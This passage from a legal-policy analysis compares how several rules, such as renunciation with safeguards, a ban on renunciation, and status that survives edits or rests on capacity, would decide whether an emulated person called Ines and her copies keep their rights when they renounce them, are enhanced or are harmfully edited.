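| A1: Ines renounces | Lost, because her signature is enough | Lost once an officer is satisfied that she intends it | Kept, because she has no power to end it | Lost unless another rule voids her signature, since no edit takes place | Kept, because signing changes no ability |
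| A2: she renounces for a copy | Lost if the copy's memory of signing counts as consent | Kept, because nobody can renounce for someone else | Kept, because no signature can end it | Lost unless another rule voids the signature | Kept, because the copy is as able as Ines |
| B1: Ines takes the modules | Lost, because she no longer fits the definition | Kept unless the state proves she meant to lose it | Kept, and she has the modules | Kept, but she goes without the modules | Kept, because she is at least as able as before |
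| B2: a copy gets the modules | Lost, because the copy never fits the definition | Kept, because the copy has renounced nothing | Kept, and a guardian can approve the modules | Kept, but the copy goes without the modules | Kept, because the copy is at least as able as Ines |
| C1: Ines loses the ability to plan | Lost, and the mind left behind can't object | Lost if she also renounces before the edit | Kept, but only a guardian can use it | Kept, with her mind intact | Lost, unless past abilities count |
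| C2: a copy loses the ability to plan | Lost, though nobody asked the copy | Kept, and a guardian can refuse the edit | Kept, and a guardian can refuse the edit | Kept, with the copy's mind intact | Lost if the edit goes ahead, but a guardian can refuse it first |

Renunciation with safeguards protects the copies more than it protects Ines, because it gives effect to her own signature. Adding the statelessness Convention's condition, that she must have another protected status first, would also protect her in A1. Until another state recognised her, the rule would work much like a ban on renunciation.

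A ban prevents the injury in C1 and C2, which the other rules allow or leave to a guardian. It does not address signatures, and in B1 and B2 it withholds a useful improvement only because the legal definition is badly drafted. Status that survives edits protects Ines's rights in every case. But in C1 she keeps rights she can no longer use, and the law still denies those rights to minds just like hers.

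Capacity-based status removes that injustice and makes Offers A and B nearly harmless. But it fails in C1, where an employer has the most to gain by destroying the capacities that the rights depend on. It therefore also needs the minimum standards, to forbid such edits, and a rule that a mind injured despite them keeps its rights.

A legislature that isn't ready to give designed minds any rights could still let emulated persons keep theirs through every edit, and it could forbid only edits like Offer C. Designed minds would still have no rights, but Ines would no longer lose hers if a firm improved her arithmetic.
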